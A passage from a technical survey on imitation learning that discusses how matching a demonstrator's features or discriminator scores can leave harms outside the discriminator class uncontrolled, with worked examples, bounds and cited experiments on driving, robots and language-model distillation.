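A matching imitator with a task reward lies in between. Matching fixes the listed features but does not limit the task reward, so the imitator earns more reward by giving up any unlisted good that competes with the task. How much it gives up depends on the environment. In the model, all attributes compete for the same resources, but a task reward that a policy can increase without affecting safety creates no such pressure. The loss is also bounded when a run has a fixed number of steps.

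Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the problem disappears if the robot holds every unlisted attribute at its starting value, because any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. They consider this hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. But an imitator has an advantage over their robot because the recordings show what the demonstrator did, including its effect on properties nobody listed.

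### Staying close to a cloned policy

One way to use that information is to train a policy by behavioural cloning, and then stay close to it while matching the features. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form of this rule. They start from any baseline policy and, among the distributions over runs that match the demonstrator's features within a tolerance, choose the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the baseline. The solution is

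P(run) = Q(run) · exp(θ·f(run)) / Z,

where Q is the baseline's distribution, f(run) lists the run's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With a baseline that picks actions uniformly at random, this amounts to a maximum-entropy method.

Two runs with the same feature totals keep the relative odds they had under the baseline. If a cloned policy takes the route past the school on 1% of trips, an imitator that uses it as the baseline will also take that route on 1% of trips, rather than on a third of them.

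The same thing happens with pedestrians. Suppose the clone drives fast in 2% of the steps with a pedestrian near and in 50% of the others. It then drives fast in only 452 of 1,000 steps, which is too few. The formula multiplies the odds of driving fast by the same factor, about 1.24, in both situations. The resulting imitator drives fast in 2.5% of the steps with a pedestrian near and in 55.3% of the others. It matches both averages exactly and does harm in about 2.5 steps, while the maximum-entropy imitator does harm in 50.

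All of this safety comes from the clone. If the clone had missed the demonstrator's caution around pedestrians, a policy that stayed close to the clone would repeat that mistake, and the matching error would still be zero. The rule's safety therefore depends on how well cloning copies behaviour that the features don't measure, which in turn depends on the recordings and the policy's inputs.

### Starting from a cloned policy

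Training could also start from the clone without any penalty for moving away from it. Ho and Ermon suggested this to speed up learning rather than to improve safety. Whether the policy stays as cautious as the clone depends on how the updates work.

Xu, Chen and colleagues analyse a method in which each round multiplies every action's probability by the exponential of its estimated value times a step size, then rescales. Suppose that, unlike in their analysis, the rewards could only be weighted sums of "fast" and "near". Pedestrians appear regardless of what the car does, so in each round the difference in value between driving fast and slowly would be the same with or without a pedestrian. Each round would therefore multiply the odds of driving fast by the same factor in both situations, so in this small example exact updates would never remove the starting policy's caution. Early rounds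 might make the car drive much too fast or much too slowly, but once training had corrected its average speed, it would again do harm in about 2.5 steps.

Experience with neural networks is less encouraging. Xu, Chen and colleagues cite four studies, from 2018 to 2024, which found that starting adversarial training from a cloned policy brings little benefit, because the policy's performance falls quickly in the early rounds. Their own analysis helps explain why. The bound on the imitation gap includes the term

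(1/K) · [ (gap of the starting policy under the true reward) − (gap of the starting policy under the first training reward) ],

where K is the number of rounds. Cloning makes the starting policy better, but the first training reward is still random and may have nothing to do with the true one. The policy therefore begins by chasing an arbitrary reward. Dividing by K makes this error fade over a long run, but it can dominate at first.

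Their pretrained reward, the logarithm of the clone's action probabilities, removes this arbitrary start. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for this reward is the clone, because the expected reward plus the entropy equals minus the policy's divergence from the clone. Later rounds replace the reward, however, so training may stop favouring the clone.

The measured decline is in task performance, and whether unlisted harms also increase is conjecture. They may, because the same weights in a neural network control behaviour in many situations, so an update that makes the car faster on empty roads can also change what it does near pedestrians. Later training will repair any damage the discriminator can detect. But if the discriminator class can't represent fast driving near pedestrians, nothing in the matching objective would restore the lost caution. Measuring an unlisted cost before and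 after adversarial training would show how often this happens.

### Do networks favour policies like the demonstrator's?

A defender of feature matching could reply that the harmful matching policies are artificial. Gradient training adjusts a particular network from a particular starting point; it doesn't search all matching policies for the worst one. Policies that behave smoothly and simply may be much easier to reach this way than a policy that speeds up whenever it sees a pedestrian.

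Ho and Ermon initialised all networks at random and used no entropy term on eight of their nine tasks, so where several policies scored about equally well against the discriminator, the choice between them must have come from the networks, the optimiser and the random starting point. On the simulated humanoid, the imitator reached the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data they tried. This fits the reply, but the discriminator was a network that could detect many differences. Good scores on the task's own cost also can't show whether the imitators resembled the demonstrator in ways the discriminator missed.

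Even if networks do favour simple policies, this would help only where the demonstrator's behaviour is simple. Driving at a steady 30 is simpler than switching between 10 and 50, so a preference for simplicity would probably prevent the harm in the speed example. In the pedestrian example, it would count against the demonstrator's policy of always slowing down for pedestrians, because that policy needs a special rule. The worst match needs one too, but the simplest match ignores pedestrians altogether and does harm in 50 steps. Maximum entropy selects the same policy. Many safety precautions are also exceptions that a person makes in rare situations, and they complicate an otherwise simple policy.

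## Which harms are likely to lie outside the class?

The choice among matching policies matters only for harms outside the span of the discriminators, and researchers disagree about how common those harms are. Those who prove guarantees tend to call it a mild assumption that the cost lies inside the class, while those who try to imitate real people tend to find this assumption too strong.

### Can a designer list what matters?

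Abbeel and Ng report, from conversations with engineers and their own work with robots, that designers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. If the main difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each feature, a method that needs only a list of features removes most of it. For this reason, Kamoutsi and colleagues and *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* both call the assumption that the true cost lies inside the class "not necessarily restrictive". They add that a program could learn the features from raw observations without labels.

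A footnote in Abbeel and Ng's paper says that the true reward for driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as the driver's "personal happiness". The practical problem is writing happiness as a function of the states. Better weights don't solve this problem, because it requires finding the features.

Learned features may miss harms too. A program that learns features by compressing observations keeps what varies most in its data. If the demonstrator always avoids a harm, the harm never varies in the recordings, so training on them doesn't favor features that represent it.

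A better argument for mildness comes from an assumption about the environment in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*. There, the m features that make up the cost also determine what happens next. The probability of moving to a state s′ is Σᵢ φᵢ(s,a)·ωᵢ(s′), where ω₁, …, ω_m are fixed distributions over states. The share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s is then

(1−γ)·ν₀(s) + γ·Σᵢ λᵢ·ωᵢ(s),

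where ν₀ is the distribution of starting states and λᵢ is the policy's average of feature i. Two policies with the same feature averages therefore spend the same time in every state. Any harm that depends only on the state will match too, whether or not anyone listed it.

This assumption is demanding because the features must include every detail that affects what happens next. On a highway, that means the position and speed of each nearby car. The assumption also doesn't help with harms that depend on the action. It holds in the pedestrian example, since pedestrians appear whatever the car does, but an exact match can still cause harm in 100 steps out of 1,000.

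Ho and Ermon, by contrast, object that linear classes are often too restrictive. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) take the same view of real highway traffic in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They want simulated drivers realistic enough to test autonomous cars against. They write that human driving is nonlinear and partly random, and that nobody knows its cost function. They therefore replace hand-written features with a neural-network discriminator and add reward terms that encode knowledge about driving.

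The two sides are partly talking about different costs. A short list of features may well cover what a driver is pursuing on an ordinary trip, but a harm is anything somebody might later object to, including things no driver consciously weighs. Even a property the designer has thought of can be missing from the features, as frequent lane changes were in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment.

Some harms lie outside the class because they depend on a combination of features, such as driving fast near a pedestrian. Others lie outside it because the discriminator's inputs omit them, because they concern whole runs, or because recognising them requires information the discriminator lacks.

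### Variables missing from the discriminator's input

The simplest missing variable is the action. Recordings that contain only states, like those in *MobILE*, are useful when the demonstrator and the learner have different controls, for example when a robot learns from a person.

Suppose a robot hand lifts a glass, and the recordings include the positions of the hand and the glass but not the grip force. A gentle grip and one that nearly cracks the glass produce the same positions, so matching those positions does not limit the risk of a crack.

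Discriminators can still detect some of these harms from their effects. *MobILE* also allows discriminators that take both a state and the next state as input. These can detect hard braking as a sudden drop in speed, even if the recordings omit the brake pedal.

The demonstrator may also know something that the learner never observes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) model this in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* as a context that stays fixed during a run and can affect both the reward and the environment. For example, a warehouse driver can read a crate's "fragile" label, but the cart's sensors can't. If half the crates are fragile and the driver goes fast only with the others, an imitator that matches the driver's average speed without reading labels may go fast with half of the fragile ones.

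Here the discriminators that matter take the context as an input, and training can't evaluate them because nobody recorded it. Swamy and colleagues replace them with functions of the history, meaning everything that the learner has observed and done so far in the run. They assume that each function in the reward class has a replacement that eventually agrees with it. Write δ(t) for the disagreement that remains at step t, and ε(t) for the matching error of the replacements at that step. Their proof gives

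gap per step ≤ (1/T) · Σₜ [ ε(t) + δ(t) ].

If the history gradually reveals the context, δ(t) shrinks to zero, and so does its average over a long run. But δ(t) stays constant if the learner's observations contain no information about the context, and more training doesn't reduce it.

The guarantee applies to a long-run average, and Swamy and colleagues say that they don't penalise early mistakes as long as the learner recovers. If each mistake has a cost of 1, a learner that goes wrong only in the first ten of 1,000 steps has an average gap of 0.01 per step. Early mistakes are acceptable when the learner is finding the right running speed, but not when the cart learns that a crate is fragile by breaking it.

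The learner also has to interpret its history correctly. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with five levers, one of which is correct in each run. The demonstrator knows which one, but the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each pull. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. If the learner starts by pulling lever 1 at random and receives negative feedback, the probability that lever 1 is correct falls from 20% to about 6% by Bayes' rule.

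In the recordings, every pull came from someone who knew the correct lever, so a pull of lever 1 is strong evidence that lever 1 is correct. If a learner trained only on these recordings treats its own random pull the same way, it assigns lever 1 a 69% probability of being correct after the same negative feedback. It then pulls lever 1 again, counts that pull as further evidence, and may keep pulling the wrong lever for the rest of the run.

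In the simulations, which lasted 2,000 steps, this happened for many settings of the two error rates. In one setting, the learner trained on recordings was right only a fifth of the time, no better than chance. A learner that did not treat its own pulls as evidence matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback carried any information.

Swamy and colleagues then tested two simulated running robots whose target speed was hidden from the learner for some or all of the run. Behavioural cloning did worse when it was given the last five steps of history. The same history didn't make DAgger worse, which asks the demonstrator for the right action in the states the learner reaches. The theorem also covers adversarial imitation, which these experiments didn't test.

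If the history contains evidence of a hidden variable, giving that history to both the policy and the discriminators can bring the harm that depends on the variable back into the class. Bhattacharyya and colleagues face a related problem with driving style, which varies between people and which no sensor measures.

### The worst runs

So far, the harms have been costs that add up step by step. People often care about something else, such as how bad the worst runs are. The occupancy measure determines the average total cost, but not the variance of the total or the chance that it exceeds a limit.

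Suppose a courier passes two junctions, each with a risky shortcut that costs 1. The demonstrator takes only the first shortcut on half of its trips and only the second on the other half, so every trip costs 1. Suppose the state at the second junction doesn't record what happened at the first. An imitator whose actions depend only on the current state matches the occupancy measure exactly by taking each shortcut with probability ½. Its trips cost 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼.

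The average is still 1, and every function of a single state and action has the same average under both policies. Yet the imitator takes both shortcuts on a quarter of its trips, while the demonstrator never takes both. Enlarging the discriminator class can't reveal this difference unless the discriminators receive more than the current state and action.

The example depends on the demonstrator's memory. Ho and Ermon use a result of Syed and colleagues that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one memoryless policy, meaning one that looks only at the current state. If the demonstrator and the imitator are both memoryless and their occupancy measures match exactly, they are the same policy, so their worst runs match too. But people remember what they have just done. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) constructs a three-step task and a demonstrator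 with memory for which every memoryless imitator gets the distribution of total reward wrong by at least 0.5 in Wasserstein distance, which here is the area between the two cumulative distributions. The courier's imitator is off by exactly 0.5 on the same measure.

Even without memory, the average mismatch can be small while the mismatch in the worst runs is large. Suppose a cart runs for 100 steps, the demonstrator never comes close to people, the discriminator detects closeness, and the matching error is 0.001. The guarantee then allows an average of 0.1 close steps per run. That average could come from one close step in every ten runs, or from one run in a thousand in which the cart drives beside somebody for all 100 steps.

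The usual measure of such outcomes is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of runs. An extra average cost of 0.1 can raise the CVaR by as much as 0.1/α if all of it falls in the worst runs. With α = 0.001, the increase is the full 100 steps. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. If the two unscaled occupancy measures, which count totals, are within Wasserstein distance δ of each other, the CVaRs can still differ by δ/α or more.

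*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compares the tail costs of generative adversarial imitation with those of its demonstrators on five simulated control tasks. The paper's own method, risk-averse imitation learning, adds the CVaR of the discriminator's cost to the training objective. The table gives the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, where lower is better and negative costs are rewards.

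| Task | Demonstrator | Adversarial imitation | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

Ordinary adversarial imitation had a worse tail than the demonstrator on four of the five tasks, and the risk-averse version had a better tail than the ordinary one on all five. But each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst 10% is five runs. On the humanoid task, the demonstrator's cost stayed below about −9,840 in 90% of runs, while the worst five averaged −4,591. One more or one fewer fall could change that average substantially. Santara and colleagues show average costs only as training curves, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is specific to the tail.

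Lacotte and colleagues used the same implementation of adversarial imitation and did not see such poor tails. They don't find this surprising, since the simulated tasks are deterministic and only the policy adds randomness. They think a gradient formula in the RAIL paper is wrong, and they corrected it before running their comparison. They also object that RAIL compares the imitator's tail with the demonstrator's average behaviour, so it does not account for how much risk the demonstrator took. Their own method compares the imitator's tail with the demonstrator's tail.

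A fairer test added randomness to the tasks. In one, a cart balances a pole, and a fifth of the pushes in one direction have a random strength. The demonstrator scored 333 on average and 294 in the worst 30% of runs. Adversarial imitation scored 296 and 109, which is 11% and 63% lower. RAIL scored 315 and 163, and the method of Lacotte and colleagues scored 319 and 208. All these scores are averaged over ten random seeds and the last 100 policies of each training run. They are better evidence that a method can do fairly well on average but poorly in its worst runs.

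Both methods compute tail risk from costs that the discriminator can represent. They would make an imitator more careful about getting close to people if the discriminator detects closeness, but they don't protect against a harm it can't represent, either on average or in the tail.

Lazzati and Metelli try to match the demonstrator's whole distribution of total reward. Their policies choose actions based on the current state, the time step and the reward collected so far, rounded to a grid. They prove that some policy of this form always reproduces the demonstrator's distribution, apart from error due to the rounding. In the courier example, the reward collected by the second junction shows whether the courier has already taken a shortcut.

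In tests on 50 small random environments with demonstrators that had memory, behavioural cloning with 10,000 recordings was off by 0.068 on average, hardly better than with 1,000. Cloning with the running total was off by 0.005. When the demonstrators had no memory, the two methods did about equally well (0.003 and 0.004), which supports the explanation that memory caused the error.

These algorithms need to know the reward, so they suit harms that someone has already specified. For unknown rewards, Lazzati and Metelli prove that a moderate number of recordings is enough in a finite environment with known dynamics, but they have no practical algorithm. Matching the exact probability of each total is much harder. In some environments, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the run, even if the learner knows the reward and the dynamics.

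### Errors that a judge can't recognise

When a language model answers a medical question with a dose, whether the dose is right is a function of the question and the answer, both of which a judge can read. But computing that function takes medical knowledge, and a judge without it will give a right and a wrong dose the same score. In effect, the discriminator class contains only the differences that the judge can recognise.

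In an early example, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open language models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the imitators as competitive with ChatGPT. But in targeted automatic tests, the imitators closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training answers covered poorly. The paper's explanation is that the imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy, and that raters often missed the difference.

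Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap is out of date. The raters also evaluated the models but had no part in training them. The result is still relevant to the assumption, because the two systems looked similar to the raters but scored far apart on tests that check for correct answers. If training had matched the raters' average scores, the guarantee would have covered what the raters noticed but left out much of the factual error.

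A learned discriminator isn't limited to a fixed list of features, which might make it a better test of imitation. *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) uses one to train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The method matches action-value moments on text from both models. An action value measures how the next token, given the text so far, affects the rest of the answer. The paper reports state-of-the-art results on following instructions and on specific tasks.

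Good scores on such tasks don't show that the discriminator could recognise a particular harm, such as a wrong dose or a security flaw in code. A discriminator learns whatever separates the two models' answers most easily, and tone, length and layout are probably easier to learn than medicine. Once the answers match in those respects, its accuracy may fall to near chance while factual differences remain, and training would then do little to correct them.

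The 2026 experiment by Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal reduced each answer to eight numbers. A wrong dose would most plausibly show up in the harmlessness score. Another language model produces that score, so detecting the error depends on whether that model can identify the correct dose. Stronger judge models will detect more errors, but the models they judge are also getting stronger.

### Checking a named harm

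An engineer who can name a harm can check whether a guarantee covers it. Four questions are enough:

1. Does the discriminator receive everything that the harm depends on?
2. Is the harm an average over steps?
3. Can a weighted sum of discriminators approximate it, or at least stay above it?
4. What total weight does that take?

Say a cart's load shifts if the cart brakes too hard. Let d be the braking force, from 0 to 1, and let the harm be 1 at any step where d is 0.6 or more. The discriminators are d and d², and a run has 100 steps.

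The answer to the first question depends on how often the recordings give the cart's speed. At ten times a second, a program can work out d. At once a second, the recordings may miss a jolt that lasts a fifth of a second, and then the check can't continue until somebody adds a sensor.

The number of hard-braking steps is a sum over steps, so it passes the second question. The event "at least one hard brake in the run" is not such a sum, but its probability can't exceed the expected number of hard-braking steps, so a bound on that expected number also bounds the probability. For a harm such as "more than ten hard brakes in a run", the engineer can add a running count to the state, which makes the harm a function of the final state.

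This harm has a problem on the third question because it jumps from 0 to 1 at d = 0.6, while any weighted sum of d and d² is continuous. The sum must therefore be off by at least ½ near the jump, which makes the general bound from the representation error useless. The upper function u = d²/0.36 still works because it is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the harm occurs.

Its total weight is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Suppose the demonstrator brakes with d = 0.05 in 40% of steps and not at all in the others, so d² averages 0.001. The imitator's rate of hard braking is then at most (0.001 + ε)/0.36. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 0.56 hard-braking steps per run.

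With an exact match, the same function limits hard braking to 0.28% of steps, and the best quadratic lowers this bound to 0.18%. The averages of d and d² alone can't give a tighter bound, because a cart that brakes at 0.6 in 0.18% of steps and at about 0.019 in the rest has the same two averages as the demonstrator, who never brakes hard.

An engineer can't work out the weights of a neural-network discriminator by hand, but can test whether such a network detects a harm. The test is to collect examples with and without the harm and train a network with the same inputs and size to tell them apart. If this network fails on new examples, the discriminator used in imitation would probably miss the harm too. If it succeeds, a network in the class can detect the harm, but this is weaker than a bound because the network may still be wrong in situations that the examples don't include.

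The simplest fix for the cart is to add hard braking as a third discriminator. This reduces the total weight to 1 and, with ε = 0.001, lowers the bound from 0.56 hard-braking steps per run to 0.1.

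## Does a larger or better chosen class solve the problem?

Adding hard braking to the discriminators lowers the bound for that one harm, but engineers can add only the harms they think of. They could instead choose a class so large that every harm lies inside it or close to it. Such classes exist, and some are simple, but the guarantee they give for a particular harm can be too weak to use. Strengthening it requires either a much smaller matching error or much more data.

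### Classes that can tell any two policies apart

Zhang and colleagues, who study generative adversarial networks, prove that a matching error of exactly zero implies two distributions are identical if the span of the discriminators is dense in the bounded continuous functions. Dense here means that for any bounded continuous cost and any tolerance, some weighted sum of discriminators, plus a constant, stays within that tolerance of the cost everywhere. If the possible inputs form a closed and bounded region, the condition is also necessary.

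Very small networks satisfy this condition. A single neuron computes σ(w·x + b), where x lists the numbers that describe the state and action, w and b are adjustable, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A weighted sum of neurons is a neural network with one hidden layer. By a classical theorem, such networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region if σ is continuous and not a polynomial. The class of single neurons therefore distinguishes any two policies with different occupancy measures, even if no neuron resembles the harm in question. For the common choice σ(u) = max(u, 0), this holds even if training limits the size of w and b, because a larger weight in the sum makes up for smaller parameters.

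Training never reaches a matching error of exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the error shrinks towards zero over a series of imitators, their average for every bounded continuous cost approaches the demonstrator's. This result does not extend to costs that jump. Suppose a demonstrator always drives at exactly 40 miles per hour, and any speed above 40 causes harm. Any smooth discriminator would find an imitator that drives at 40.01 almost indistinguishable from the demonstrator, and one that drives at 40.0001 even more so, but both imitators cause harm at every step.

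### How slowly a cost can come under control

Density is a yes-or-no property and gives no rate. Zhang and colleagues say density doesn't explain why people use larger and deeper discriminators when a single neuron would be enough. They explain the practice by the weight needed to represent a cost, the compatible coefficient from earlier. Adding functions to a class can lower that weight, and so improve the bound, even if the span stays the same.

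The cable in the corridor shows the difference. That harm peaked at 1 in the middle of a narrow strip and had a slope of 2,000 on either side. Three neurons represent it exactly:

2,000·max(x − l, 0) − 4,000·max(x − m, 0) + 2,000·max(x − r, 0),

where l, m and r are the left edge, middle and right edge of the strip. The total weight is 8,000. No other combination of neurons with slope one needs less, because each unit of weight can change the slope by at most one, and the slope of this harm changes by 2,000, then 4,000, then 2,000 again. With a matching error of 0.01, the bound is 80 per step for a harm that can't exceed 1. For the class of all functions with slope at most one, the weight was only 2,000 and the bound 20. The larger class is four times better and still useless here.

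The worst-case gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues consider every cost with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most one, and study how well single neurons of the form max(w·x + b, 0) limit the gap across all these costs. For d inputs scaled to lie in a ball of radius one, the largest gap is of order ε^(2/(d+3)), up to logarithms. If the discriminator learns from m samples, and the policy class and optimiser are perfect, the gap shrinks like m^(−1/(d+3)). The table shows what these rates imply, leaving out constants and logarithms.

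| Number of inputs | Matching error needed for a gap of 0.1 | Data needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 16 times as much |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 256 times as much |
| 14 | 0.000000003 | 131,072 times as much |

The simple hopping robot in Ho and Ermon's experiments has 14 inputs, made up of 11 observations and three action values. Their humanoid has 393 inputs, and the same formula would require a matching error of about 10^−198. Matching directly on all these smooth costs hardly helps, since halving the gap for 14 inputs would still take about 16,000 times as much data.

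These rates describe the worst case among smooth costs. If a few neurons with small weights can represent a harm, its bound stays proportional to ε regardless of the number of inputs. An engineer who can't name the harm has no way to tell which case applies.

### What a richer class costs in data

A richer class needs less weight to represent a cost, but it is harder to estimate from recordings. The usual measure of this difficulty is again Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best function in the class can match random labels of +1 or −1. The score is the average of the label times the function's value over the recorded pairs. Because the labels are random, a high score means that the class can fit patterns in any sample, including ones that the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't have.

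With 10,000 pairs, constants between −1 and 1 score about 0.008. All functions between −1 and 1 score 1 if no pair repeats, because one of them reproduces every label. More recordings don't lower that score. Zhang and colleagues show that the problem is real and not just a loose bound: if the true distribution is uniform over a continuous region, any finite sample stays at the maximum distance from it over this class. (They add that training on such a strong distance could still produce a good match over a weaker class.)

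Between these extremes, complexity grows slowly with the number of functions. For a list of N functions with values between −1 and 1, a standard bound on the complexity with m samples is √(2·ln N/m). Take the 44 functions that Wiliński and colleagues used for language-model answers, scaled to this range, along with their negatives. With 10,000 samples, the bound is 0.030. For a million functions and their negatives it is 0.054, less than twice as much. A class needs many samples when its functions can vary independently from one state to the next.

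Xu and colleagues recommend a compromise on the size of the class. Their bound multiplies the estimation error by the compatible coefficient, and enlarging the class raises the error but lowers the coefficient. Nobody can find the best compromise from the recordings alone, because the coefficient depends on the unknown cost. A class that is ideal for the task reward may be poor for a narrow harm.

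The formal measures are a rough guide to real networks. Xu and colleagues bound the complexity of a discriminator with L layers by a quantity of order L^(3/2)·s^(L−1), where s limits how far each layer can stretch its input. With s = 2, going from two layers to five raises this quantity about 32-fold. Yet they report that reducing the number of layers had no significant effect on the imitators' performance. Similarly, when Li and colleagues halved the width of their reward network, which serves as the discriminator, the imitator's score fell from 4,170 to 4,110. Shrinking the policy network instead, from 1,024 units per layer to 256, reduced the score to 705.

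### Reproducing accidents in the recordings

When a discriminator class can distinguish almost every state, training comes close to matching the recordings one state-action pair at a time, including whatever happened in them by chance. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a flight path. If the demonstrator's few recorded flights happen to pass through some trees more often than usual, the learner may learn to fly through the trees to match.

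Their proof uses two states, A and B. The demonstrator always takes the same first action, which leads to A or B with equal probability, and the run then stays in that state. A different first action, which the demonstrator never takes, makes B more likely. Suppose each later step in B has a cost of 1, each run has 100 steps, and there are 100 recorded runs. By chance, 55 of them might end up in B, a typical deviation from the expected 50.

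A learner that relies on these frequencies will sometimes take the second action. This worsens the match at the first step but improves it at all 99 later steps. If the learner ends up in B in 55% of runs, it incurs the cost of about five more steps in B per run than the demonstrator. Swamy and colleagues prove that in this kind of environment, the gap with N recorded runs is at least of order T/√N, with a probability that doesn't shrink as N grows. Halving this bound takes four times as many recordings.

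The class in this example detects the cost perfectly. A class with a single discriminator, equal to 1 in B and 0 in A, would mislead the learner just as much. A larger class makes the problem worse because the learner has to reproduce more chance features of the recorded runs at once. The paper's upper bound for this kind of matching is of order T·√(|S|/N), where T is the length of a run, |S| is the number of states and N is the number of recorded runs. Ignoring constants, a warehouse grid with 2,500 cells would need about 250,000 recorded runs to reduce that bound to a tenth of the run's length.

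Behavioural cloning avoids the mistake in the two-state example because it copies the action it saw in each state and ignores how often each state occurred. Its worst case is of order |S|·T²/N, since one error in an unfamiliar state can ruin the rest of a run. With two states and 100 steps, this is better than the worst case for discriminator-based imitation only above roughly 20,000 recordings.

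Swamy and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call replay estimation:

1. Split the recordings in half and clone a policy from the first half.
2. Run the cloned policy many times in a simulator.
3. Use the simulated runs to estimate the demonstrator's averages for as long as a run has stayed in states where the clone is reliable. For the remaining steps, use the second half of the recordings.
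4. Match these combined averages.

In the two-state example, the simulated runs would end up in B almost exactly half the time, and the learner would have little reason to take the second action. For finite tables of states, and for certain linear models, the gap falls to the smaller of T^(3/2)/N and T/√N, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, these are 0.1 and 1. Replay therefore reduces the gap for a rich class, at least for designers who have an accurate simulator, but it has no effect on a harm that the class can't represent.

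### Two experiments that point in opposite directions

The main evidence for larger classes comes from results like Ho and Ermon's (2016). The table shows their scores on five simulated robots, using the largest set of recordings for each (25 runs, or 240 for the humanoid). Higher scores are better.

| Robot | Demonstrator | Feature matching (linear class) | Game-based method (convex class) | Neural discriminator |
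|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,571 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 6,717 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Ant | 4,228 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

With 25 recorded runs instead of four, feature matching's score fell from 734 to 502 on HalfCheetah and from −2,053 to −5,122 on Ant. Sampling error should shrink with more data, so the likelier explanation for the poor scores is that the linear class left out something important about these movements. The neural method also optimises a different objective, a classification score instead of a difference in averages, so class size may not explain the whole gap between the two methods.

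The richness of the neural discriminator class also seemed to do very little harm. With four HalfCheetah runs of about 50 state-action pairs each, the trained policy scored 4,516, slightly above the demonstrator. For 200 pairs and discriminators between −1 and 1, the sampling term in Xu and colleagues' bound is already 1.63 (with δ = 0.05), although no difference in averages can exceed 2. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing here, but the method still worked, at least on the cost that Ho and Ermon measured.

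An experiment by Li and colleagues in 2025 suggests the opposite. An agent moves for 20 steps on a nine-by-nine grid and earns reward only in the top right corner. A move succeeds 65% of the time and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. The learner has a single recording, in which the demonstrator earned a reward of 8. The learner gives a reward of 1 to any state and action that appear in the recording and 0 to everything else, then practises on the grid with these rewards.

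Li and colleagues varied the reward class by dividing the grid into blocks and requiring the reward to be constant within each block. Blocks one cell wide give 81 regions, blocks two cells wide give 25, and blocks three or four cells wide give nine. Averaged over five random seeds, the learner with one-cell blocks did about as well as behavioural cloning, which acts at random in cells it hasn't seen. With larger blocks, it did much better and came close to the best possible score.

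A 20-step recording covers at most a quarter of the cells. If every cell has its own reward, the learner gets no guidance in the cells the recording misses. With larger blocks, reward from a demonstrated cell spreads to its neighbours, which are usually good places to be too. Neural discriminators probably get a similar benefit because they tend to give similar states similar scores, which may be why the two experiments disagree.

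The same coarseness can hide a harm. Suppose one cell in a three-by-three block contains a hole, and the demonstrator always walks around it. The learned reward is the same for all nine cells, so it doesn't discourage the learner from stepping into the hole. A reward table with one entry per cell could represent the difference, but a single recording can't show whether the demonstrator avoided that cell on purpose. Li and colleagues measured only the task reward, for which large blocks were a good choice.

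### Adding a harm by name

An engineer can add a suspected harm to the class without otherwise enlarging it. The harm's coefficient then falls to 1, as with hard braking. The statistical penalty is usually negligible. In the example with 44 functions and 10,000 samples, a 45th function raises the complexity bound by about a quarter of one percent.

Matching still allows the imitator's rate of harm to exceed the demonstrator's by ε, which is large compared with the rate of a rare harm. Matching also pulls the imitator towards the demonstrator's rate even when the imitator could do less harm. Designers therefore often add the harm to the training objective as a penalty.

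Bhattacharyya and colleagues did this in their work on simulated drivers. They used a public dataset of 45 minutes of traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, with car positions recorded ten times a second. Traffic ranges from free-flowing to fully congested. During training, the simulator replays the real traffic but lets a single learned policy drive some of the cars. By the end of training, the policy controls 100 cars at once.

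The method is called reward augmented imitation learning, or RAIL. (Risk-averse imitation learning, which penalises the discriminator's cost in the worst runs, has the same acronym but is a different method.) A neural discriminator supplies one part of the reward, and fixed penalties supply the other:

- R for a collision;
- R for driving at least 0.1 metres off the road;
- R/2 for braking harder than 3 metres per second squared.

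If a car does several of these at once, only the largest penalty counts. In a second version, two of the penalties begin earlier as a warning. The off-road penalty rises gradually once a car is within half a metre of the edge, and the braking penalty rises as braking increases from 2 to 3 metres per second squared.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared this method with the same multi-car imitation without penalties. The penalised policies had much lower rates of collisions, off-road driving and hard braking, though the paper gives these rates only in charts. They also stayed closer to the real cars' positions and speeds over 20 seconds. The paper suggests that the penalties helped the imitation by steering exploration away from bad states.

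The discriminator could probably detect these harms. It received the observations and actions as input, and the listed observations include the car's acceleration and indicators for collisions and leaving the lane. The unpenalised policies probably fell short because training hadn't reduced the matching error enough, or because rare events contributed too little to it. So the study is good evidence that penalties help with harms somebody has named and a simulator can detect, but little evidence about harms outside the class.

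### A different guarantee

To see what a penalty guarantees, suppose training minimises

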